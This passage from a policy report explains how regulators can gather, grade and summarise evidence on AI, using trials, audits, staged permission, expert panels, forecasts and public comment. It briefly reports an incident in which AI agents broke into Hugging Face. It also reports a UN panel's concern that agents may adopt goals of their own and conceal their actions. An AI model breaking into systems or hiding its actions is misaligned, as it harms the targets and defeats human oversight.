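| Main result | People who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness | Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms |
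| What remains uncertain | Whether AI friendship causes loneliness, results from it, or neither | Whether fewer cancers appear between screenings |

The group screened with AI had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but the difference could be due to chance. This outcome matters a great deal to patients because cancers found between screenings have usually caused symptoms, whereas a higher detection rate may partly reflect slow-growing cancers that never would have. The trial is strong evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers, but weaker evidence that it prevented illness. It also tested AI in only one country's screening programme, and hospitals elsewhere may work differently.

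To test whether AI companions affect loneliness, researchers could offer a companion app to a random half of a group of volunteers and measure everyone's loneliness before and after. Few ethics committees would approve such a trial with lonely 15-year-olds. A less intrusive trial would vary one feature, such as a reminder to take a break, among people who already use the app. Technology companies often compare versions of a product this way, so a regulator could ask for the results of any comparison that measured users' wellbeing.

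For the cyber model, a regulator might offer the model to a random half of the country's hospitals and count break-ins in both groups. Suppose 5% of hospitals normally suffer a break-in each year and the model would halve that. The trial would need about 900 hospitals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and many countries don't have that many hospitals. The regulator could instead measure how many days hospitals take to repair known security flaws. A much smaller trial would be enough because every hospital would contribute data, but the regulator would have to assume that quicker repairs prevent break-ins.

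### An audit of a hiring system in use

Trials are rarely possible once an organisation has used a system for years, but its records may still show who gained and who lost. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment service. Its staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and send employers a shortlist. The system is much narrower than a frontier model, but the audit's method would suit any product that helps people make decisions about others.

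The auditors obtained about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs a candidate with a vacancy and includes details such as sex, age, country of origin, salary band and how far the candidate got. The auditors divided the process into seven stages, from the arrival of a vacancy to the employer's decision. They compared the candidates with the city's workforce, then calculated how often each group reached the shortlist. Dividing one group's rate by the most successful group's rate gives a ratio. In American practice, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign.

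The auditors found gaps when they split the data, although the service's overall results looked fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that could be due to chance.

| Group | Reached the shortlist | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, jobs paying under €15,000 | No significant difference | Men, same jobs | 1.01 |
| Women, jobs paying €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | Men, 9.45% | 0.79 |
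| Women, full-time jobs | 9.00% | Men, 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Women aged 46–55 | 10.4% | Men aged 46–55, 13.3% | 0.77 |
| Non-binary candidates | 3.51% | Men, 11.89% | 0.30 |

The figure for non-binary candidates rests on only 285 records, so it is very uncertain. No candidates aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The service may have failed to reach them or filtered them out, or someone may have removed their records before the audit.

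Galdón-Clavell makes no claim about what caused the gaps, because no one could tell which part of the process was responsible. TalentClue did not tell the agency or the auditors how it matches and ranks candidates. The agency's staff kept no record of their search terms or of their reasons for rejecting people, and employers did not report back on the shortlists. The data also lacked candidates' skills and experience, so the auditors could not compare equally qualified men and women.

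The significance tests may make the results look more certain than they are, because one person can appear in many records. The paper also states that 24% of records lack the candidate's gender, yet it counts over 240,000 records each for men and women. These figures can't both be true of the same 497,000 records, so a regulator should ask for the counts behind each ratio before acting on it.

The gap between men and women on the shortlist fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The share of all candidates who were shortlisted also fell, from about 18% to 9%. That alone would have halved the gap to a little over three points, so something else must have narrowed it further. An audit of only 2017 or only 2022 would have missed these changes.

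New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, but not of the hiring process around them. Galdón-Clavell cites a study of 391 employers covered by the law, which found that only 5% had posted an audit and that 96% of the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.80. Barcelona's overall hiring figures would also have passed such an audit. Regulators should therefore ask for results by stage and by group, and require organisations to record search terms and rejections from the start.

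### Permission that loosens as data accumulate

A regulator can also make measurement a condition of permission. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an October article in Becker's Hospital Review, describes how supervision loosens.

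- **First 100 patients:** a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
- **Up to the 500th patient:** a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
- **After that:** a physician checks a sample every week.

The thresholds limit how many people a bad system could harm before somebody notices. After 100 patients without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 500 it could still be as high as 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for an acne cream, but it would be far too high for a drug that can kill.

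The weekly sample can take weeks to reveal errors. Suppose the AI treats 400 patients a week and a physician checks 20. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong, the physician has about an 18% chance of finding an error in a given week and about an 87% chance over ten weeks. Physicians could find errors sooner by concentrating on unusual patients and those who return with a complaint, while keeping a smaller random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

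A regulator that copies the scheme should also require a specific result at each threshold, because a patient count measures only how much experience the system has. It might allow the move to later review only if physicians changed no more than two of the first 100 prescriptions, and require a return to full approval after any serious injury. The count should also restart when the company replaces the model, because results from the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

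The same approach would suit the cyber model. The developer could begin with 50 vetted security teams and keep full logs, extend access to 500 teams after 60 days if the logs showed no attack on an outside system, and then begin general sales and monitor only a sample of use. Someone would have to read the logs, and customers who are fixing weaknesses in their own systems may not want the developer to keep records of that work. Staged permission cannot work for a model with public weights, because nobody can recall the weights after release.

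### What regulators could ask developers to share

*Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, considers three ways to learn how people use AI: transparency reports, direct sharing with researchers, and tools that let users donate their own conversations. Donation gives researchers full text with the user's consent, but attackers won't donate their conversations. A regulator could combine these with the methods above in one set of duties for the largest developers.

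| What the developer shares | Who receives it | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly totals for a common list of uses, with the sampling method and the classifier's error rates | The public | How use is changing, and how companies differ |
| Bans, reversed bans and the results of tests with imitation attackers | The regulator, with totals for the public | Whether misuse is growing |
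| Grouped answers to questions from outside researchers | The researchers, then the public | Slow or unexpected effects |
| Results of randomised comparisons that measured harm or wellbeing | The regulator | What a feature does to its users |
| Counts from searches for a few named dangers | The regulator | Whether rare and serious misuse occurs |

Privacy is the most serious objection. Grouped totals can still reveal who people are if a group is small, and readers can sometimes work out a hidden number. If a table reports 100 conversations as 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", the remaining conversation must be "high". Before publishing the pilot's data, Anthropic gave it to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of computing credit to try to identify users. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

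This is encouraging evidence for grouped totals, but it comes from a single test of data that excluded business customers. A company's questions to the cyber model could reveal which of its systems are weak, so the developer would need larger minimum group sizes for business data. Anthropic already plans to raise its minimums substantially. Higher minimums hide more of the uncommon uses, so counts of named dangers should go to the regulator separately, with a limit on who may read the flagged conversations.

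Developers may also object that competitors could learn from usage figures which products sell. The regulator can reduce this risk by publishing shares instead of absolute numbers, or by waiting six months to publish them. A developer has a much weaker case for withholding the same figures from a regulator that is bound to keep them confidential.

Anthropic calls its pilot slow and resource-intensive, and it took about six months from the start of the partnerships to publication. Computing was probably a small part of the cost. If a conversation averages 5,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $5, reading 250,000 conversations costs about $6,250, though long coding sessions would cost far more. Most of the effort seems to have gone into refining questions and reviewing the results by hand. A developer could spread that work over many reports by preparing a standard set of questions once and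 rerunning it every quarter. The regulator could then limit custom studies to a few each year.

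## Reviewing and summarising the evidence for policymakers

When an official reviews the conditions on the hypothetical cyber model, the file may contain a government test, two outside evaluations, 30 incident reports and a dozen academic papers. Some of these will contradict each other, and the official may have one afternoon to read them, so someone has to summarise the file without hiding the contradictions.

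### Judging one study and combining many

A reviewer who judges a single study asks whether its result follows from its method. A reviewer who combines studies must also choose which ones to include, and a poor selection can mislead policymakers even if the reviewer judges each study correctly. To prevent this, reviewers should write down how they will search for studies and which ones they will accept before they look at any results.

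An official can read every published paper carefully and still not know which results went unpublished. Suppose 20 teams test a safeguard that does nothing. At the usual 5% threshold, about one will find a statistically significant effect by chance. If only that team publishes, the official will see one respectable study that wrongly reports an effect.

Counting the studies on each side is not a reliable way to summarise evidence. Suppose four small trials each find that an app reduces loneliness by three points on a 100-point scale, with a margin of error of four points. None of the results is statistically significant, so a reviewer counting studies might report four failures. Pooling four trials of equal size halves the margin of error to two points, so the true reduction is probably between one and five points. But pooling helps only if the trials measured the same thing and didn't share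 a fault. If all four recruited unusually cheerful volunteers, pooling would narrow the margin of error without correcting the bias.

### How medicine grades certainty

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a standard way for health researchers to rate a body of evidence. Reviewers rate their certainty about each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. A high rating means they are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and a very low rating means the true effect is probably quite different.

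Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies usually starts with a low one. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons: flaws in how researchers ran the studies, conflicting results, evidence about different people or outcomes from those in question, too little data, and signs that some results went unpublished. They can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden it.

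The evidence seems to conflict on whether a year of using an AI companion makes teenagers lonelier. In Gallup's survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, reports that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as much as human contact does. The table shows how a reviewer might rate each kind of evidence on this question, assuming that the short-term evidence comes from randomised trials on adults.

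| | Short-term trials | Gallup's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High | Low, because participants chose whether to use AI |
| Flaws in the studies | No change, if the researchers ran them well | Down one: lonely people may seek out AI, and most samples were not random |
| Different people or outcomes | Down two: adults instead of teenagers, and weeks instead of a year | No change for age, though one survey cannot follow anyone for a year |
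| Too little data | No change, if the trials were large | No change, with almost 16,000 people |
| Certainty about the effect of a year's use on teenagers | Low | Very low |

The same trials could provide moderate or high certainty about how adults feel after a few weeks, so certainty should be rated for each claim rather than each study. The findings also conflict less than they appear to, since a chatbot could comfort people for an evening and isolate them over a year. An official would have weak grounds for a ban but good grounds for asking companies to run longer comparisons.

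GRADE fits the cyber model less well. It was designed for questions such as whether a treatment helps patients, and has no obvious starting level for a model's score on a hacking benchmark. Evidence about a disaster that has never happened would always get a very low rating. An official would be seriously mistaken to read this as "low risk", because it means that nobody knows how large the risk is. GRADE allows strong recommendations on weak evidence in some cases, such as when a patient may otherwise die, and a regulator can apply the same exception to irreversible harms.

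### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The best-known summary of evidence on frontier AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it, according to a UK government notice. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The second edition has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI.

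Governments nominate advisers but do not control the text. The advisory panel has representatives from the EU, the UN, the OECD and 29 countries, including China but not the United States, where most frontier developers are based. A team of more than 30 people writes the report, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. The advisory panel, senior researchers, civil society groups and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic then review a combined draft. Bengio and colleagues say the writers had full discretion and took up comments "where appropriate".

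This arrangement keeps any government or company from vetoing a finding, but readers have to trust the writers' judgement about which comments to accept. The UN's climate panel publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies. Doing the same here would let outsiders check whether a company had persuaded the writers to drop a finding.

Much AI research appears before peer review, so the 2025 edition also accepted unreviewed papers. The writers looked for signs of quality such as clear methods, stated limitations and a fair discussion of objections. These criteria help in judging individual papers, but a second team applying them could still choose a different set.

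The writers usually record disagreement as a range of possibilities. They consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically. The team includes Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor, who have argued for different standards of proof in AI policy, so a range may be the most specific forecast they could all accept. An official can't tell from it how many of the writers expect a slowdown.

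The second edition is narrower than the first. It focuses on "emerging risks" from the most capable models and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly because the UN panel covers broader concerns. It adds scenarios and forecasts based on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) created the UN panel and asks its 40 experts to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. They write one report a year, and shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. Their work should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and it does not cover military AI.

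According to the Inquirer, three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates before the UN secretary-general proposed the panel's members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. An American representative complained that the selection was not transparent.

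The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Its main warning is that safeguards are not keeping up with AI's capabilities. Policymakers may find it more useful to know what the panel could not conclude. For example, the panel writes that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological weapons, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. It also found over 40 types of governance instrument and little evidence of how well any of them work. The next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

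Several rules protect the panel's independence. Members serve in a personal capacity, disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their term, and promise to take no instructions from governments or anyone else. UN staff help with drafting but answer to the panel on content. The panel names its donors, which are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

Critics doubt that this is enough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that four members work mainly for large American technology companies. It adds that the resolution never settled how the panel should make its own rules, whereas an assembly of governments decides matters such as conflicts of interest for the UN's climate and biodiversity panels. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its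 Independence*, object that the report leaves unclear how the panel secures and demonstrates its independence. Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (September 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. The panel could publish every declaration and keep members from drafting passages about their own employers or funders. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* goes further, recommending a main committee with no direct ties to industry or government and at most three industry-linked specialists in each working group. This would make the findings easier to trust, but it would exclude many of the people who know how frontier models work.

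An official should also be careful about treating the two assessments as independent. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, two more members of the UN panel are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, and the UN report cites that report. If both reach the same conclusion, the second adds less support than an independent assessment would.

### Old evidence and company evidence

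In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour. In November, METR put the figure at up to 27 hours. METR requires agents to succeed in only half of attempts, but this lower bar is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The UN panel's July report cites a study in which the length of tasks that agents can complete doubled every four to seven months, already a slower rate than METR's latest estimate.

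Both bodies have responded by publishing more often. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who lead the *International AI Safety Report*, explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they began issuing shorter Key Updates. The second Key Update followed in November 2025. The UN panel released its first thematic brief, an "advance unedited version", on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. The climate panel takes six or seven years over each cycle, which allows thorough review but would be too slow for AI models that developers replace within months.

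Reviewers can save effort by updating only what goes out of date. A benchmark score may be obsolete when the next model appears, while a finding that patients leave out important symptoms when they consult a chatbot will probably last longer. If reviewers date each claim, officials can see which ones to check again.

Evidence from companies needs different treatment, because leaving it out would remove most of what anyone knows about unreleased models and internal safeguards. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* put an asterisk beside references that came from AI companies. A reviewer can also write the summary twice, with and without those sources. If the conclusion about the cyber model's filter changes when the developer's own tests are excluded, the official should know that it depends on them. Academic papers with industry funding need the same check.

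### When experts disagree

Experts sometimes agree on the facts but disagree about what they mean. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledges in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release for its first brief, that OpenAI overlooked basic security practices. But the panel is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reply that the panel is treating a company's misconduct as a technical mystery and sidelining ordinary corporate liability.

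More data about the break-in may not settle the disagreement, because both causes could have contributed. But the two sides favour different remedies, and a summary should make that difference clear. An official who reads only the panel's account might fund research on training methods and never ask whether OpenAI should be liable. The brief does at least separate what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do later, so a reader can accept the first and question the second.

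An average can hide disagreement among experts. Suppose five experts put the chance that a model is dangerous at 0.5% and five others put it at 15%. The average is 7.75%. With the costs in the earlier worked example, that average would justify restricting the model without a test, although the 0.5% estimate would justify testing it first. The average is reasonable to use if the official has to decide today. But if there is time, finding out why the two groups differ by a factor of 30 could be more useful than getting another expert's estimate.

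A consensus text can hide minority views. The UN panel's report represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point, so outsiders can't tell which points met resistance. A panel could publish the spread of its members' estimates, collected anonymously before any discussion so that a famous chair is less able to sway them. It could also print short signed dissents. An industry could use one dissenter to suggest that the science is unsettled, as tobacco companies did, so a dissent should cite its evidence and the panel should state how many members share the dissenting view.

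### Forecasts as evidence

Officials also have to make decisions about models that don't exist yet, for which the only evidence is forecasts. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed that by July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

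An official who relies on an expert panel should therefore plan for faster progress than the panel's central estimate. Suppose a panel expects an AI agent to be able to break into well-defended networks in 24 months, assuming that abilities double every seven months. If they double every 3.6 months instead, the agent would reach that ability in about 12 months. A regulator that needs 18 months to hire testers would be ready in time at the slower rate but about six months late at the faster one.

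Simply halving every forecast would be a mistake, though. Todd's results cover one period of rapid progress, and many of the forecasts probably failed for the same reason, so they provide much less evidence than their number suggests. Somebody who always predicted faster progress would have scored well in those 18 months but would do badly in a slowdown. Errors in forecasting benchmarks and revenue are also weak evidence about the accuracy of harm forecasts. Models could improve faster than expected while attacks increase more slowly, for example because defenders use the same models.

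Company leaders did comparatively well in Todd's scoring, perhaps because they see unreleased models. But they also gain from high expectations, so a regulator should ask for the test results behind their forecasts.

Regulators can learn whose forecasts to trust by asking panels for probabilities on questions that will be resolved within six months, then scoring the answers. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance scores 0.64 and one who gave it 70% scores 0.09. A good score on one question could easily be luck, but scores on 50 varied questions begin to show skill. Where possible, rules should also depend on what AI systems have been observed to do instead of when they are predicted to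 do it, so that a poor forecast affects only the preparations.

### What a summary needs before a rule can use it

A summary can inform an if-then rule if it shows officials how certain each finding is, what is missing and when to check again. The entries for the cyber model might look like this.

| | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Experts are concerned about cyberattacks. | The model can break into weakly defended networks (high certainty). It will increase successful attacks on hospitals (low certainty). |
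| Gaps | More research is needed. | Nobody has tested the model against active defenders. Such a test could change the second rating. |
| Update date | The field is moving quickly. | These findings apply to the March version. Reviewers will check them by 1 June, or sooner if the developer changes the model or its filter. |
| Recommendation | The model is too dangerous to sell. | None here. The regulator's policy staff set out the options in a separate paper. |

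Words such as "likely" need a number, because readers interpret them differently. The climate panel uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%.

Even a body that is supposed to keep findings and recommendations apart can easily mix them up. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the UN panel's second brief advises countries to choose technology based on their problems, resources and priorities. This advice is sensible, but it depends on values and budgets as well as research. Two governments can accept the same finding about the cyber model and still choose differently because only one has well-protected hospitals. Both can use a summary that contains only findings, and a minister who dislikes the recommended restriction then has less reason to attack the science.

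## Bringing evidence into public debate

Suppose everybody accepts the same forecast for the hypothetical cyber model. If anyone can buy it, banks will repair their systems faster and have 50 fewer break-ins a year, but small hospitals, which have nobody to run it, will have 10 more. If only vetted security teams can use it, banks will have 30 fewer break-ins a year and small hospitals will have 2 more.

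An official who wants the fewest break-ins would choose general sale, which prevents 40 overall, compared with 28 under limited sale. Another official might choose limited sale, because under general sale patients would bear the risk while bank customers got the benefit. Compared with limited sale, general sale prevents 20 more break-ins at banks but causes eight more at hospitals, so the choice depends on whether a hospital break-in is more than two and a half times as bad as one at a bank. Research on costs and deaths can inform that judgement, but it can't settle how to weigh a patient's safety against a customer's money, or whether it is fair to put hospitals at risk for the benefit of banks.

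Testers have no special authority on such questions. The people who bear the risk, and the politicians who answer to them, need a way to see the evidence and argue about it.

### Public comment in the United States

Congress often leaves the details of a law to federal agencies. An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone, considers them and issues the final rule. This procedure, called notice and comment, comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Levin (2025) explains that courts long treated an agency's duty to answer comments as part of the test for whether its rule was arbitrary. About a decade ago, the Supreme Court first described this duty as a procedural requirement of the act itself. A court may therefore strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection.

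An agency can also publish a request for information before it proposes a rule. This is a good way to collect evidence early, but commenters can be less sure of an answer because there may never be a final rule to challenge.

Anyone may comment, but individuals and organised groups do so very differently, according to research described in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025). Individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information, while organised groups tended to send enormous submissions that seemed designed to fill the record for a later lawsuit.

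### Who cites what in comments on AI

One way an industry could exploit this procedure is "information capture", in which a company supplies so much technical material that the regulator comes to depend on it and other groups can't keep up. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this by counting the sources that commenters cite.

They collected 40 federal dockets on AI (files of comments on a proposed rule or a request for information) from ten agencies. Each docket had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets held 13,698 comments. After they removed 10,452 comments under two pages, along with duplicates and files without readable text, 2,664 remained.

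The researchers first marked the citations in 107 comments by hand. They then gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model separate instructions for finding citations in hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists, and compared its output with their own marking. The model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on the type, and at least 80% of what it returned was correct. The researchers sorted the resulting 26,540 citations into websites (54%), research articles, government documents and legal sources.

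The table shows how often each group cited sources compared with businesses, for comments of the same length. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
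| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Businesses cited less than every other kind of organisation and relied mostly on websites. Their trade associations cited far more law, which suggests that companies leave the legal argument to them. About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. This share did not differ reliably between kinds of organisation once the researchers allowed for differences between individual organisations.

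Of 779 commenters, 56% also cited their own work at least once, but just 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Universities wrote 40% of the research they cited and businesses wrote 16%, which contradicts the statement in the paper's discussion section that businesses most often refer to their own research. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was preprints, compared with 39% for universities.

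Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. If there is a risk, they think it lies with the few organisations that repeatedly cite themselves, whatever their sector. They also point out that companies that call for evidence-based policy supply less evidence than their critics.

### What the count leaves out

The study is good evidence that businesses do not cite more than other groups, but much weaker evidence that they have no information advantage.

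The worry about information capture is partly about volume, but the comparison controls for length. A company that sends 80 pages may cite less per page than a university that sends five and still take up most of an official's week. The researchers also removed attachments, so a long technical report appended to a comment would not count. A technical report on a company's own site may count as a website, like a blog post. A developer's most useful knowledge often has no published source. If the cyber model's developer writes that its filter stops 99% of attacks, the claim adds nothing to the citation count, and nobody else can check it.

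Individuals are largely missing from the study. They wrote 8,327 of the short comments that the team removed, and most of the others were form letters. Removing short comments makes sense in a study of citations, since a one-paragraph comment rarely has any, but these comments can still contain evidence. The paper reproduces two nearly identical letters, one from an artist and one from the owner of a small animation business, who both say that they made a decent living until recently. An official may reasonably count the shared text once, but should still want to know how many people could truthfully sign it. A survey of animators would show this better than a count of letters.

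The study did not measure influence either. Many of the dockets have not led to a rule, so they have no outcome to compare with the comments. Businesses can also reach officials through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress.

### How often a comment changes a rule

A 2026 study by Alexander Love, cited by Tran and colleagues, gives some idea of how much comments influence other federal rules. It covered 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record that will hold up in court while keeping control of the policy.

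*When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than substantive requests. Agencies answered legal objections in the most detail but rarely changed policy because of them.

The two studies count different things, so their percentages are hard to compare. Both suggest that a long, respectful reply from an agency is a poor sign of influence. Neither can show how many changes the agency would have made anyway, or how often it softened a proposal beforehand because it expected objections.

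An agency that wants useful evidence from comments can ask more specific questions. For the cyber model, it could ask "How many days does your organisation take to repair a known flaw?" instead of "What are the risks of AI?", which would invite slogans. The specific question would produce data, even from someone who has never read a research paper. The agency can also ask commenters who paid for the evidence they cite and whether they produced it themselves. Afterwards, it can publish a table of the main requests, giving for each the change it made or its reason for refusing.

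A regulator that invites public comments needs to know that they come from real people. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2026) article, the case for AI-assisted public consultation collapses if the input does not reflect genuine human views. A model can write 10,000 letters with no sentence in common, and these would pass a check for duplicates. Asking a random sample of commenters to confirm that they wrote in would catch many fakes at little cost, although some real people won't reply.

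### Issue advocates and honest brokers

*The Honest Broker*, a 2007 book by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., distinguishes several roles that experts can take in a policy dispute. An issue advocate uses evidence to narrow the choice to the policy they support. An honest broker sets out a wider range of options and the evidence on each. A science arbiter answers factual questions and leaves the choice to others.

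In the cyber case, an issue advocate might cite the successful break-ins and ask for a delay. An honest broker would compare delay, limited sale, and closely monitored general sale, and explain who gains and loses under each. A science arbiter would report how often the model broke in.

Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as honest brokers because they cite every kind of source, and businesses as issue advocates because they cite little. This inference is weak because a campaign group can cite research, law and news reports all in support of a ban. The researchers acknowledge that their data do not record which policies a comment supports, so the labels are guesses.

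Advocacy is a legitimate part of public debate, and hospitals should be free to argue for their patients. Officials have trouble when an advocate poses as a broker. One simple check is to ask an expert to describe the best case for an option they oppose, then ask its supporters whether the description is fair.

### How an expert report shaped California's SB 53

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, and asked a group of academics for advice. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. CalMatters reported that its draft report, published in March 2025, urged lawmakers to require more transparency about how companies make and operate their models. Newsom released the final version, the *California Report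 on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI transparency, called the report a positive step in its *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In July he expanded it and said the additions followed the experts' recommendations. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

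| What the experts recommended | What SB 53 did |
|---|---|
| Tell the public more about safety practices | Taken up: large frontier developers must publish a safety framework |
| Report harmful incidents | Taken up, with a narrow definition of an incident |
| Protect whistleblowers | Taken up, though the bill already did this before the draft report appeared |
| Have outsiders assess the risks | Partly taken up: developers must describe how they use outside assessors but need not hire any |
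| Protect independent researchers from legal action | Dropped |
| Avoid thresholds based on computing power alone | Partly taken up: computing power defines a frontier model, but the heaviest duties also depend on the developer's revenue |

The July version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that duty before the final vote. The law therefore makes developers disclose more about their safety practices but gives outsiders little power to check those disclosures. A later measure, SB 813, partly fills this gap by setting up a framework for certifying independent organisations that verify AI. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists it among the state's AI measures.

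The report probably influenced the law, because the disclosure and incident-reporting duties entered the bill within weeks of the report's final version. The governor had vetoed the previous bill, SB 1047, and the senator made a second veto harder to justify by basing the next bill on the work of the governor's own experts. An equally good report that no official had requested would probably have less influence. But a governor who picks the experts can also influence which options they consider, and developers' fierce opposition to SB 1047 had already made a law based on disclosure more attractive than one based on liability.

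### A citizens' assembly in Switzerland

Expert reports and public comments leave out most of the people a decision would affect. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members of the public partly by lottery, give them time and information, and ask them for recommendations.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly held in November 2025. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. The Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses in the French-speaking part of the country. The organisers sent a questionnaire to each address, and 734 people answered, of whom 177 were willing to attend for four days. The organisers then used a weighted lottery to pick 40 people who matched the population as closely as possible in age, sex, education and political views.

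Volunteering skewed the group, and the weighted lottery partly corrected this. People with a university education made up 44% of those who answered, 49% of the volunteers and 38% of the final 40. The most right-leaning people made up 11% of those who answered, 7% of the volunteers and 8% of the final 40. The lottery could not correct for interest in the subject, because nine in ten people invited never answered.

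On the first day, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center explained how AI works, and two members of the national parliament discussed regulation and data security. More expert talks followed on the second day. The participants then chose five issues, worked on them in groups, and voted on the final wording. They made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent audit body, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans.

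In an exit survey, 39 participants said they viewed AI more favourably, on average, than before. The change was statistically significant, but the survey had no control group, and people don't always remember their earlier opinions accurately. Participants also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11.

That rating is reassuring about how the staff behaved, but it is little help in judging what the participants weren't told. EPFL paid for part of the assembly, and one of its professors gave the main introduction. In one proposal, the participants asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example. They may have had excellent reasons, and nothing suggests that anyone pressured them. Still, an organiser that could benefit from the recommendations should let somebody else choose the speakers.

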